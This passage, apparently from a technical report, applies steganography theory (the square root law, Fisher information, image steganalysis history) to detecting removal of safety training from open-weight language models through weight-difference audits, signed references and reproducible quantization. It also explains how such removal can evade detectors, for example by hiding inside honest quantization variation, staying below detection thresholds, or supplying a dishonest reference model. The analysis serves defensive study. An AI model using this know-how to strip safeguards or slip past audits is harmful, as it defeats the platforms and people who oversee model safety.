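Under the square root law, a cover 100 times larger permits only ten times as many changes. With I = 1 and D = 0.02, a cover with a million elements permits √40,000 = 200 changes, and a cover with 100 million elements permits 2,000.

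Suppose, for example, that the cover is a row of fair coins and the hider sets some of them to heads. Filler's formula for elements with two values gives I = (p − q)²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the usual chance of heads and q is the chance after the hider sets a coin. Here p is 0.5 and q is 1, so I is 1. Among a million fair coins, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500. If the hider sets 200 coins to heads, about half of them already showed heads, so the count rises by only about 100, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

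If the hider instead replaces a fixed 1% of the coins, the number of extra heads grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n.

| Number of coins | Replacements at D = 0.02 | Share replaced | Extra heads if the hider replaces 1% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 | 1 standard deviation |
| 1 million | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 standard deviations |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 100 standard deviations |

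With a million coins and 1% replaced, a detector could count heads and set its threshold halfway between the average counts with and without the replacement. It would be wrong less than once in a million tries. With 10,000 coins, the same detector would be wrong about 31% of the time.

The permitted number of replacements also depends on how often the replacement coins land heads. If they land heads 60% of the time instead of always, I falls to 0.04 and 1,000 of a million coins can be replaced. If they are as fair as the originals, I is zero, the replacements are undetectable and the square root law no longer applies.

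The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. If the number of changes grows faster than √n, some detectors can achieve error rates arbitrarily close to zero once the cover is large enough. If it grows more slowly, every detector's performance approaches random guessing. If it grows in proportion to √n, D approaches a level that depends on the constant of proportionality.

### Changes and message length

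The law limits the number of changes, but a message can contain more bits than there are changes, because the choice of which elements to change also carries information. Choosing one position out of a million can convey about 20 bits. In theory, with the best possible coding, 200 changes among a million elements can carry about 2,700 bits, and 2,000 changes among 100 million can carry about 34,000. The message length then grows roughly as √n × log n, which is somewhat faster than √n but still far slower than n.

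The two prisoners share a secret key that selects the positions, so that the recipient knows where to find the message. Ker showed that the key must grow at least in proportion to the message for the square root law to hold. A shorter key allows too few possible choices of positions, and a detector can exploit this.

### Covers with dependent elements

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so independent coins are a poor model. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for covers that form a stationary Markov chain, where the probabilities for each element depend on the value just before it and the same probabilities apply along the whole chain. For instance, if one pixel has the value 100, the next is more likely to be 101 than 200.

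The proof also assumes that the hiding is imperfect and that the hider alters each element independently, with probabilities that depend only on that element's value. Filler's dissertation gives the full argument. Imperfect hiding must change how often at least one pair of neighbouring values occurs, so a detector can count that pair. The influence of one element on later ones fades exponentially with distance, so elements far apart are almost independent. The count's random variation therefore still grows with √n, as it does for coins.

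Another condition is that any value can follow any other with positive probability. Without it, the Fisher information can be infinite. If 200 never followed 100 in innocent covers, a single change that produced this pair would expose the hider, however large the cover was. The digits of π, which Böhme rules out as a cover, are the extreme case because any change to them can be detected.

A warden who has the original cover can see any change to it, provided the comparison is free of noise. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) studied a warden who may know the cover but receives the altered object only through a noisy channel. The noise gives the hider some protection, and a square root law applies again.

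Images are two-dimensional, so a chain that runs along the rows misses the links between rows. In the 2010 talk, Ker conjectured that the law also holds for Markov random fields, in which each element depends on its neighbours in every direction, as long as that influence fades exponentially. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, extended the law to fields of this kind. They include the Ising model, in which each point on a grid tends to match its neighbours, and chains whose probabilities vary from place to place, as they would between a clear sky and a gravel path.

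These covers are closer to photographs than coins are, but they are still mathematical models. Ker therefore distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb that people take from it, which is that the amount that can be hidden safely in any imperfect system grows with the square root of the cover's size. The theorem holds for every detector within the models it assumes. Only experiments can support extending it to real images, as the rule of thumb does.

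### Tests on real images

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) ran the first large test of this law in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. They used three hiding methods, some for uncompressed images and some for JPEG files, and four detection methods. They varied the sizes of the images and the messages and measured how detectable each combination was. The results closely matched the law.

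Filler reprints one of the results, for the kind of changes F5 makes. The researchers grouped JPEG images by the number of usable elements and searched for the largest message that kept the detector's average error at a fixed level. They then fitted the message size to a power of the cover size. The power should be 0.5 under the square root law and 1 under proportional growth. It was 0.53 when they fixed the error at 10% and 0.54 at 25%.

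These results rule out proportional growth for that method and detector. But the covers in this plot had only about 16,000 to 250,000 elements, so the fit is much weaker evidence about covers thousands of times larger.

A decade later, *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the JPEG experiments with newer tools. The hiding method was J-UNIWARD, which concentrates changes in textured areas, where they are harder to notice. The detector calculated 22,510 statistics for each image, compared with 274 for the 2008 JPEG detector. Vlasov tested 9,539 photographs taken by one person with one camera, and then 10,000 photographs from a standard research collection taken with several cameras.

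Vlasov cropped the photographs to different sizes and tried four rules for how the message length should grow with the number of pixels N. If the law holds, a message of constant length should become harder to detect as the image grows, one proportional to N should become easier, and one proportional to √N should stay about equally detectable. The results fitted the law on both sets of photographs.

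The fourth rule, √N × log N, also appeared to keep detectability steady. This makes sense for a hiding method that uses efficient coding, but the experiment can't easily separate this rule from √N, because log N rises by only 14% between one million and seven million pixels.

Vlasov's experiment was also a harder test of the rule of thumb. The original theorem for many covers applies to a single JPEG image only if its blocks of 8 × 8 pixels are independent. This assumption did little harm in 2008, when most JPEG detectors examined each block separately. Vlasov's detector also measured relationships between blocks, so the theorem does not cover the experiment, but the results still followed the square root pattern. One weakness is that the smaller images may differ from the larger ones in content as well as size, because Vlasov always cropped towards the centre of the photograph.

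### The constant for a given cover

Two covers of the same size can have very different safe limits, because the limit depends on the Fisher information, I. Quadrupling I halves the permitted number of changes. The law describes how the limit grows with cover size but doesn't give the value of I, which depends on both the covers and the hiding method.

Filler proposed comparing hiding systems by their "root rate", the number of bits they can hide per square root of the cover's size at a fixed level of detectability. To calculate it, Filler fitted a Markov chain to three collections of images: 4,547 uncompressed camera photographs, 2,375 scans of film negatives, and the same scans after JPEG compression and decompression. The original scans had the highest root rate, which Filler attributed to their higher noise. Randomly raising or lowering a pixel's value by one was also harder to detect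 than replacing its last bit, as earlier experiments had found.

Unexpectedly, the decompressed JPEG images had a higher root rate than the camera photographs, which made them appear to be safer covers. Filler suspected that the model was at fault, because JPEG compression leaves patterns that extend too far for a chain linking only neighbouring pixels to capture. A detector that looked for those patterns could do better than the calculated constant suggests. Leaving some of a cover's structure out of the model is dangerous for the hider, because it can make changes look safer than they are.

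Ker tried to avoid this problem by estimating the Fisher information directly from a very large collection of images, using small groups of pixels. This gets harder quickly as the groups grow, because two eight-bit pixels have 65,536 possible combinations of values, three have about 17 million, and four have more than four billion. Ker's estimates matched Filler's on how the two hiding methods compare, but differed for images with structure that Filler's model leaves out, such as decompressed JPEGs.

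### How close practical detectors come

Filler also calculated the performance of the best possible detector for a Markov chain cover with many elements and few changes. This detector computes how much more likely the object is if someone altered it than if nobody did. Its scores for unaltered and altered objects form two bell curves whose centres are √(2D) standard deviations apart. With D = 0.02, that distance is 0.2, so the detector would catch only about 1.7% of altered objects at a 1% false positive rate, well below the 4.4% limit from Cachin's inequality. Its AUROC would be 0.56.

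The warden would need to know both distributions exactly to build this detector, and nobody knows them for real images. Vlasov points out that experiments have to use the best detectors available, since no optimal one exists. The experiments therefore show how the performance of particular detectors changes with cover size, but not how far those detectors are from the limit.

The warden doesn't need complete knowledge, however. Filler notes that the square root law applies whenever the warden can build any detector that does better than guessing. To use the detector that counts heads, for instance, the warden only needs to know how often heads normally occur. A weaker detector has a worse constant, so the hider can make more changes before being detected, but the detector's errors still approach zero if the hider keeps altering the same share of ever larger covers.

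In practice, the cover size at which this happens depends on the detector, and the theorem gives no figure for real images. In 2011, Filler judged that detectors were not yet reliable enough to make imperfect hiding unusable.

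## Which of these limits apply to model weights

The square root law protects a hider because the warden has never seen the original cover. A platform that checks a model can often get the original. If an upload is labelled as a known open-weight release, or a fine-tune of one, the platform can download the release and subtract one set of weights from the other. The payload in safety removal is also a behaviour rather than a message, so it does not get longer when the cover has more room.

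### What a known original changes

If the upload should be an exact copy, the innocent distribution in Cachin's terms puts all its probability on the original file. Any altered file has probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the limit on detectors disappears. Comparing the two files reveals even a single changed weight among eight billion, however careful the remover was, and never flags an exact copy.

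Few platforms can insist on exact copies. Once a platform accepts fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies, an innocent model could be any of the many that people might make from the original. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one Llama model and more than 1,000 of one Qwen model on Hugging Face in July 2025. A change to the weights is therefore not suspicious by itself, and the platform has to determine what kind of change it is.

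The weight difference is now, in effect, the cover, and a safety removal can hide in the ordinary variation among benign edits. Cachin's limit applies again, but nobody knows the exact distribution of benign edits, just as nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. The original model still helps a great deal, because subtracting its weights cancels everything the two models share and leaves a difference that is usually far smaller than the weights themselves.

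### Why hashes fail on compressed copies

Comparing hashes is the easiest way to use a known original, but it works only on the exact file the developer published. Most people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy that someone else made. A checker could try to repeat the quantization and compare the result with the copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how often that is possible for GGUF, the usual file format for such copies.

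In the common GGUF types, the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight, so that the weight is roughly the scale times the number. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.068 is stored as 7 and decoded as 0.07. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error in the block. Some builds of the program multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference in rounding can change which one the program picks, and with it the stored numbers.

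Liu and Tsai quantized one Qwen model into four types on two computers with different processors. Repeated runs on the same computer always gave identical files, but the two computers produced different files for three of the four types. An untampered quantized copy therefore has no single correct hash.

They then examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which had no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded enough about how the publisher had built the quantizing program for an outsider to repeat the process. The count was zero partly because the rule was strict, requiring information that the format has no field for. By a generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198.

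The obstacle is smaller than that result suggests. For four Qwen repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the publisher's description: a compiler setting that controls the rounding, and the precision chosen for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, bit for bit, on one type of processor. Although it is not the default, using the same compiler setting everywhere also made their two computers agree on all four types, with no measurable loss of quality.

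Calibration data are harder to reproduce. Many publishers run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, and the quantizer then rounds those more accurately. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text, none of the 186 sets of importance values matched the published ones exactly. The values typically differed by about one part in 18,000, but that was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file containing these values.

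Without an exact match, a verifier can only check whether the discrepancies look like honest rounding. In Liu and Tsai's tests, tampering scattered evenly through the model could go unnoticed in up to about 0.2% of the weights (three million in a model with 1.5 billion), or more if the verifier had to allow for a wider range of computers. A targeted edit also escaped their statistical test. Honest variation gives someone removing a model's safeguards some of the protection that a noisy channel gives a steganographer whose warden knows the cover.

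### Signed references

A comparison with the original model is reliable only if the platform's copy of the original is genuine. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for checking this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hashes. If someone alters a weight, its file no longer matches the manifest, and if they alter the manifest too, the signature check fails.

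A valid signature shows who signed a model, but not that the model refuses harmful requests. The standard accepts keys vouched for by their own owners, so someone who strips a model's safeguards could validly sign the result under another name. Users must therefore also check who signed the model. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM address, and calls model signing an experimental feature.

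Developers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle platform on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that people who deploy NVIDIA's signed models still have to set up the signature check at download themselves.

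Signatures also do not carry over from a model to its derivatives. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, and Liu and Tsai stress that this person's signature proves where the compressed file came from, not that it is faithful to the original. They propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything they used, so that others can repeat the work.

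Successfully repeating the compression verifies only that step. If the full-precision file had already lost its safety training, a quantization done without tampering would still pass. The checks therefore have to start from the developer's own release, and Liu and Tsai were able to trace the files back that far for the one repository they tried.

A signature on the original is enough for detecting safety removal, because the detector can then measure how far any derivative has moved from that original. The measurement depends on using the right reference. In an audit, Hurtado mistakenly compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the version from before instruction tuning. The energy fraction fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which still counted as detection. The weight difference now included everything that instruction tuning had changed, but the abliteration was still the largest part of it.

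The audit failed when the reference was dishonest. It passed both stripped models that Hurtado tried, with gap ratios of 0.69 and 0.73, and neither model had needed further training. Two models are a small sample, but the failure follows from the design, since both signals measure only the distance from whatever the auditor accepts as the original. Hurtado therefore wants platforms to verify the reference with a hash signed by its publisher, or with hardware that attests how the model was made, and to reject any reference that the uploader supplies. Running the same audit on the reference might add protection, though Hurtado has not tested this. The stored measurements that Messenger's scanner uses in place of a full reference model would need a signature for the same reason.

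### When an edit stands out from noise

With a genuine reference in hand, the platform still has to tell a removal from a benign edit. An idealized model shows what makes this easy or hard. Suppose that a benign edit changes every entry of an n-by-n weight matrix by an independent random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Rounding during quantization is probably the benign edit that comes closest to this. A remover adds one piece of strength t, with output direction u and input direction v:

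ΔW = noise + t u vᵀ

Here t is the singular value that the edit would have without the noise. The noise has singular values of its own. Its n² squared entries add up to about n²s², and so do its n squared singular values, so a typical singular value is about s√n. The largest is close to 2s√n. One might expect the edit to stand out only when t exceeds this maximum, but half of it is enough. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that for large matrices the largest singular value of the weight difference approaches:

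- t + s²n/t, if t is greater than s√n
- 2s√n, if it is not

The proof turns the question into an equation. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of the noise. For a square matrix, a number z above all of them is a singular value of the weight difference when

average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) = 1/t

The left side is largest when z is at the edge of the noise, where it equals 1/(s√n), and it falls as z increases. If t is below s√n, then 1/t exceeds that maximum, so the equation has no solution and the edit leaves no singular value outside the noise. If t is above s√n, the equation has exactly one solution, z = t + s²n/t.

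Some large language models have activations of 4,096 numbers. With n = 4,096, √n is 64, so the threshold is 64s and the noise reaches up to 128s. An edit at the threshold contributes 4,096s² to the sum of squared changes, and the noise contributes 4,096 times as much, so the edit becomes visible once it accounts for about 1/4,096 of that sum.

| Strength of the edit | Share of total energy | Largest singular value | Cosine similarity between u and the main output direction |
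|---|---|---|---|
| 32s | 0.006% | 128s | 0 |
| 64s | 0.024% | 128s | 0 |
| 96s | 0.055% | 139s | 0.75 |
| 128s | 0.098% | 160s | 0.87 |
| 320s | 0.61% | 333s | 0.98 |

An edit of strength 96s is weaker than the largest component of the noise, yet it produces a singular value of 139s because some of the noise lines up with the edit and adds to it. The last column matters for tools such as WeightWatch, which interpret the main directions of a weight difference. The main direction starts to resemble the edit's own just above the threshold, but below the threshold it is noise, and interpreting it would reveal nothing about the edit.

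In this model, the largest singular value is also much more sensitive than Hurtado's energy fraction, which reaches 0.5 only when the edit is about 64 times as strong as the threshold. A defender who expects this kind of noise should compare the largest singular value with the next few, not with the total.

Ordinary abliteration, which deletes whatever a matrix writes along the refusal direction, would be easy to detect. If the weights have a typical size w and the refusal direction is not special in other respects, the deleted part has a strength of about w√n. The detection threshold is s√n, so the edit is detectable whenever the benign changes, of typical size s, are smaller than the weights. If rounding moves each weight by a tenth of its typical size, the strength of the abliteration is about ten times the threshold.

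A better test would not help much if the defender knows nothing about the edit's direction. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) reviews proofs, for closely related models, that no test can reliably detect an edit below the threshold when every direction is equally likely. A test can still do better than guessing. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (2018) cites a result for a similar model in which the best test's scores form a bell curve below the threshold, much as they do for Filler's Markov chain covers. The scores for altered and unaltered matrices then overlap only partly.

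### Testing along a known direction

A defender who has the original model can calculate its refusal direction, and so does not have to search every direction. If an edit writes along the refusal direction, the defender can set u to that direction and look only at what the weight difference does along it:

uᵀΔW = t vᵀ + noise

This is a list of n numbers instead of n². Without an edit, each number is random with standard deviation s, and their squares add up to ns² on average, with a standard deviation of s²√(2n). An edit increases the sum by t², so it becomes noticeable when t² is comparable to s²√(2n), or when t is on the order of s·n^(1/4).

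For n = 4,096, the squares should add up to about 4,096s², with a standard deviation of about 91s². An edit of strength 16.5s adds 272s², or three standard deviations. Such an edit has about a quarter of the strength needed to stand out among the singular values, and only 1/62,000 of the total energy. The defender can estimate s from the other directions. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) cites a theorem by Ingster and Suslina that no test can improve on the n^(1/4) rate if the input direction v is completely unknown.

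For ordinary abliteration, even v is known, because the deleted part depends only on the refusal direction and the original matrix. A defender with both can calculate exactly what the edit should look like. The test then uses a single number with standard deviation s, so an edit of strength 3s would already be three standard deviations from zero. This advantage shrinks if the remover's refusal direction differs from the defender's, and other methods of safety removal may not produce an edit of this form.

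Hurtado tested a similar score on real models. It measures how much of the original matrix's output along the refusal direction, and a few related directions, is missing from the suspect model. On held-out model families, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of stripped models flagged and the share of benign ones passed) of 0.82. The energy fraction, which ignores direction, scored 0.81, and the combined audit scored 0.89. Knowing the direction therefore helped much less in practice than it does in the idealized model.

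The most likely explanation is that real benign edits do not look like noise. Many people fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which limit the rank of the weight difference to a small number chosen in advance. Even in full fine-tuning, what the model learns tends to be concentrated in a few directions, which is why WeightWatch works. Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for mathematics and for writing image prompts in ordinary instruction-tuned models. A harmless fine-tune can therefore be far above the s√n threshold, so a platform can use the threshold to judge whether an edit is visible but not whether it is suspicious.

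Strong benign edits also interfere with the test along a known direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, so an unrelated edit adds on average only 1/4,096 of its energy to the test. Because energy is the square of strength, a benign edit of strength 1,056s would add as much as a removal of strength 16.5s.

Some benign edits point along the refusal direction. Hurtado considered counting the energy fraction only when the edit's main direction matched refusal, but found that this did not reduce the confusion with safety removal, because training that strengthens refusal also matches it. The audit still needs the gap ratio to distinguish such training from safety removal.

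### A behaviour of fixed size

The square root law limits how many changes a hider can make without being detected, but it doesn't set a minimum number of changes needed to remove safety training. The lack of a minimum hardly matters in steganography, because a hider with a larger cover usually wants to send a longer message. But someone removing safety training wants the model to stop refusing, whatever the model's size.

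If the payload needs k changes among N independent elements, the approximation for the KL divergence becomes D ≈ I × k²/(2N). If k stays fixed as N grows, D falls towards zero and the changes become harder to find. The table uses I = 1 and starts from 200 changes in a million elements. Its last two columns give Cachin's limit on the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate.

| Changes the payload needs | Changes among 100 million elements | Limit on the gap, 1 million elements | Limit on the gap, 100 million elements |
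|---|---|---|---|
| The same number in any cover | 200 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A number that grows with √N | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A number that grows with N | 20,000 | 0.10 | None |

Larger models help the remover in the first case and the detector in the last. The numbers do not transfer to real models, because real weights are not independent and training rarely replaces a few of them while leaving the rest alone. The comparison still shows the need to measure how fast the smallest edit sufficient to remove safety grows with model size.

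Some evidence suggests that a behaviour can take very little information to specify. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a training method that can adjust a language model through as few as one trainable number. An earlier method needed at least 560 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each of seven matrices in each of 80 layers. But the study trained models to reason, not to stop refusing. A single trainable number can also change many weights at once, because all the adapted matrices share it, so the number of trainable parameters is little evidence of how visible the change would be.

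In the idealized noise model, ordinary abliteration is no harder to detect in larger models. The strength of the edit and the detection threshold both grow as √n, so their ratio stays at w/s however wide the matrices are. A test along the refusal direction improves with width, because its threshold grows only as n^(1/4). A remover would benefit from size only with an edit whose required strength grows more slowly than these thresholds. Whether such edits exist for refusal is an empirical question.

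None of the detector studies directly measured how model size affects detection. Messenger tested models that other people had already modified. Hurtado's main results also came from such models, and Hurtado's only experiment with deliberate evasion used a single model of 1.5 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues used four original models of about the same size. A direct test would take models of very different sizes from one family, look for the smallest edit that removes refusal from each, and compare detection rates at the same false positive rate.

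Liu and Tsai measured this indirectly by comparing honest compressed copies of Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The share of bytes that differed between builds increased with model size. If this continues in larger models, a verifier will have to tolerate more honest variation in them. These are the models whose misuse matters most, because FAR.AI found that the gap in dangerous capability between stripped and intact versions widened with size. Three sizes from one family are only weak evidence of a trend, and the extra variation may not be the kind that could hide a safety removal.

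### Spare precision is storage room

Other research appears to show that models have enormous room for hidden content. In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained three small neural networks to sort malicious software into ten families. They then overwrote more and more of the lowest bits of every weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They could overwrite 21 of each weight's 32 bits in the simplest network before accuracy dropped, 22 in a convolutional network, and 24 in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

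Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that most bits were expendable in all of them. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that 19 to 27 bits per weight were expendable in that study, and uses the same redundancy to compress models.

Much of this is due to the number format. A standard 32-bit number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. Overwriting the lowest 20 bits leaves the sign, the order of magnitude and the first three digit bits intact, so no weight changes by more than an eighth of its value. Language models have far fewer spare bits, because developers now commonly publish them with 16-bit weights and users often compress them to about four bits.

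These experiments measured accuracy but not detectability. An inspector who compares such a model with its original can immediately see the overwritten bits. Even without the original, an inspector may notice them. For example, converting a model from bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, to 32 bits leaves the lowest 16 bits of every weight at zero, so any text stored there is obvious. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), which assumes an inspector who examines the weights, rules out storage in the lowest bits for this reason.

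The figures also measure the effect of arbitrary data, which shifts the weights in no particular direction. A safety removal has to shift them in a direction that alters the model's behavior, so the number of expendable bits does not indicate how large a removal could go unnoticed.

The two kinds of payload also differ in how easily a platform can destroy them. Zhang and colleagues note that a censor who suspects hidden messages in images can scramble the lowest bits of every image, which erases the messages and leaves the pictures looking the same. Quantization would do much the same to text stored in the spare bits of a model. But it doesn't reverse safety removal, since most of the stripped models that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies.

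## How hiding and detection in images improved against each other

Nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs, so neither side in image steganography can derive its best strategy from theory. Instead, each side has learned from the other. Somebody publishes a hiding method, somebody else finds a statistic that reveals it, and the next method preserves that statistic. This has gone on since the late 1990s, much of it on shared image collections with a shared way of scoring, so readers can check which side gained and when.

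Researchers usually score a detector by its detection error, the average of its miss rate and false positive rate at the threshold that minimizes this average. Guessing gives an error of 50%. A detector that misses 15% of altered images and flags 5% of unaltered ones has an error of 10%. Researchers state the payload in bits per pixel. At 0.4 bits per pixel, a 512 × 512 pixel image holds about 105,000 hidden bits, or 13 kilobytes, which is enough for several pages of text.

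### The last digit and the histogram

Replacing the last binary digit of a pixel's value can change 100 to 101 or 101 to 100, but it can never change 100 to 99 or 101 to 102. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, call this a structural asymmetry, and detectors had their first success by exploiting it. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with the value 100 and 600 with the value 101. If a random-looking message fills every last digit, each of these pixels is equally likely to end up at 100 or 101, so the counts become roughly 800 each. Photographs seldom have so many pairs of values with nearly equal counts, so a detector can spot the hidden message by counting such pairs.

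Counting pairs works less well when a short message is scattered over the image. In 2001, Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and Rui Du published a more sensitive test. They estimated that digit replacement could safely hide at most 0.005 bits per pixel, or about 160 bytes in a 512 × 512 image. Luo and colleagues cite a test that works even when the hider has changed only one pixel in 2,000.

Hiders could easily fix the asymmetry with least-significant-bit matching. When a pixel's last binary digit doesn't match the message bit, the sender adds or subtracts one at random, so 100 can become 99 as well as 101. The counts of paired values such as 100 and 101 then no longer even out, so detectors had to look at how neighbouring pixels relate.

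OutGuess, a program that hides messages in JPEG files, attempted a more ambitious repair. It hid the message in some of the file's numbers, then altered others to restore the original histogram, the count of how often each value occurs. A detector that checked only the histogram would find nothing wrong, but the extra changes disturbed other properties of the image. Altering the numbers inside JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks creates small jumps at the borders between blocks, and in 2002 Fridrich, Goljan and Dorin Hogea attacked OutGuess by measuring those jumps. When Fridrich compared several JPEG methods two years later, OutGuess was the easiest to detect.

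The same three researchers broke F5 in 2002. F5's shifts towards zero distort the histogram, but measuring that distortion requires an estimate of the original histogram. They obtained one by decompressing the image, cropping a few columns of pixels so that the new blocks wouldn't line up with the old ones, and compressing it again. The result resembles the original cover closely enough to serve as a reference. A warden without the original could therefore recover part of the advantage that a platform gets from a reference model.

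By 2007, Fridrich, Tomáš Pevný and Jan Kodovský estimated that an average greyscale JPEG could safely hold only about 0.05 bits per usable number.

### Fewer changes for the same message

Hiders could also make fewer changes. With plain digit replacement, half the digits are already right by chance, so each change carries two bits on average. A code can improve on this. Take three pixels with last digits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let the recipient read two message bits from them:

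- first bit = x₁ + x₃ (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd)
- second bit = x₂ + x₃ (read in the same way)

If only the first bit is wrong, the sender changes x₁. If only the second is wrong, the sender changes x₂. If both are wrong, changing x₃ corrects both. One time in four, no change is needed. The sender therefore makes 0.75 changes on average to embed two bits, which is about 2.7 bits per change. F5 already used codes of this kind.

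Longer codes can hide the same message with fewer changes. At 0.4 bits per pixel, plain replacement changes 20% of the pixels, whereas the best possible code that only flips last digits changes about 7.9%. Since the KL divergence grows with the square of the share of pixels changed, this reduction alone would cut the divergence to about a sixth. If the sender can also choose between adding and subtracting one, the minimum share falls to about 6.3%.

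Once codes approached this minimum, hiders could gain little more by reducing the number of changes, but they could still choose where to make them. Codes from the mid-2000s let a sender declare some pixels off limits without telling the recipient which ones. Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler developed with Jan Judas and Fridrich, let the sender assign a penalty to changing each pixel, which the recipient does not need to know. The code then finds a set of changes that carries the message with close to the lowest total penalty.

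### HUGO and the price of a change

The total cost of the changes is their distortion. If changing a pixel up or down has the same cost c, the best strategy changes it with this probability:

p = 2e^(−λc) / (1 + 2e^(−λc))

The sender adjusts λ until the changes carry exactly the required payload. With λ = 1, a pixel of cost 2 changes 21% of the time and a pixel of cost 6 only 0.5%. Coding was already a solved problem, so the sender's remaining task was to set the costs well.

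HUGO, which Pevný, Filler and Patrick Bas introduced in 2010 in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*, calculated the distortion from each pixel change using the statistics of SPAM, the leading detector of the time. SPAM subtracted each pixel from its neighbour and counted how often each run of three consecutive differences occurred. It limited the differences to between −3 and 3, giving 7³ = 343 possible runs. It kept one set of counts for horizontal and vertical directions and another for diagonals, for a total of 686 statistics.

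HUGO extends the range to −90 to 90, which gives 2 × 181³, or about 12 million counts. Its distortion is the weighted total of how much the counts change:

distortion = sum over all runs of w(d₁, d₂, d₃) × |count in the cover − count in the altered image|

w(d₁, d₂, d₃) = 1 / (√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) + σ)^γ

In the standard settings, σ and γ are both 1. The weight is 1 when three consecutive differences are all zero and falls as the differences grow, so a disturbance in a smooth area counts more than one in a rough area.

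Four pixels of clear sky with values 100, 100, 100, 100 have differences of 0, 0, 0. Raising the second pixel to 101 changes the differences to −1, 1, 0. The count for the old pattern drops by one and the count for the new pattern rises by one. These changes have weights of 1 and 0.41, so the total distortion is 1.41. Four pixels of gravel with values 100, 90, 110, 90 have differences of 10, −20, 20, and raising the second pixel by one changes them to 9, −19, 20. The weights here are 0.032 and 0.033, so the distortion is about 0.066. Each pixel belongs to many such runs, but for these two runs the distortion is about 22 times as high in the sky as in the gravel.

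Pevný, Filler and Bas reported that HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as least-significant-bit matching could at the same level of security. They measured this with the detectors available in 2010, which HUGO's distortion was designed to defeat.

### The BOSS contest

HUGO's designers then invited other researchers to break it. Their contest, Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS), ran from September 2010 to January 2011. Participants received 1,000 greyscale images and had to say which ones contained a message. HUGO had hidden messages in about half of them, at 0.4 bits per pixel. Participants knew the algorithm and the payload, and they could run HUGO on a large collection of training photographs to make as many examples as they liked.

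The winning team, which included Fridrich, Kodovský, Goljan and Vojtěch Holub, classified 80.3% of the images correctly, even though some came from a camera that took none of the training photographs. With 1,000 images, chance could shift that figure by about 2.5 percentage points either way. During the contest, accuracy against HUGO at this payload rose from 65% to 81%.

By Böhme's standard, HUGO was already broken at 65% accuracy. The later rise to 81% is more informative because HUGO did not change during the contest, so the whole gain came from a few months of concentrated work on detection. HUGO protected differences between adjacent pixels. The winners went outside that model by combining thousands of statistics on how far each pixel departs from a prediction based on several neighbours.

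After the contest, Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, turned this approach into a general method. The detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error, called the residual. In the row 100, 102, 104, the average of the outer two pixels predicts the middle one exactly, so the residual is 0. If a hider changes 102 to 103, the residual becomes 1. Subtracting the predictions removes most of the picture, so a change of one step is much easier to see in the residuals than in the original pixel values. Fridrich and Kodovský used many predictors and counted combinations of neighbouring residuals, which gave 34,671 statistics. They combined many simple classifiers, each trained on part of these statistics.

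### Avoiding clean edges

Rich models made changes easier to detect in some of the places where HUGO most often hides data. The pixels along the edge of a pillar, for example, differ sharply from those beside it, so HUGO gives changes there a low distortion score. But the edge is smooth along its length, and a predictor that runs in that direction can still detect a change. Holub and Fridrich therefore designed WOW in 2012 to make changes only where the image is unpredictable in every direction.

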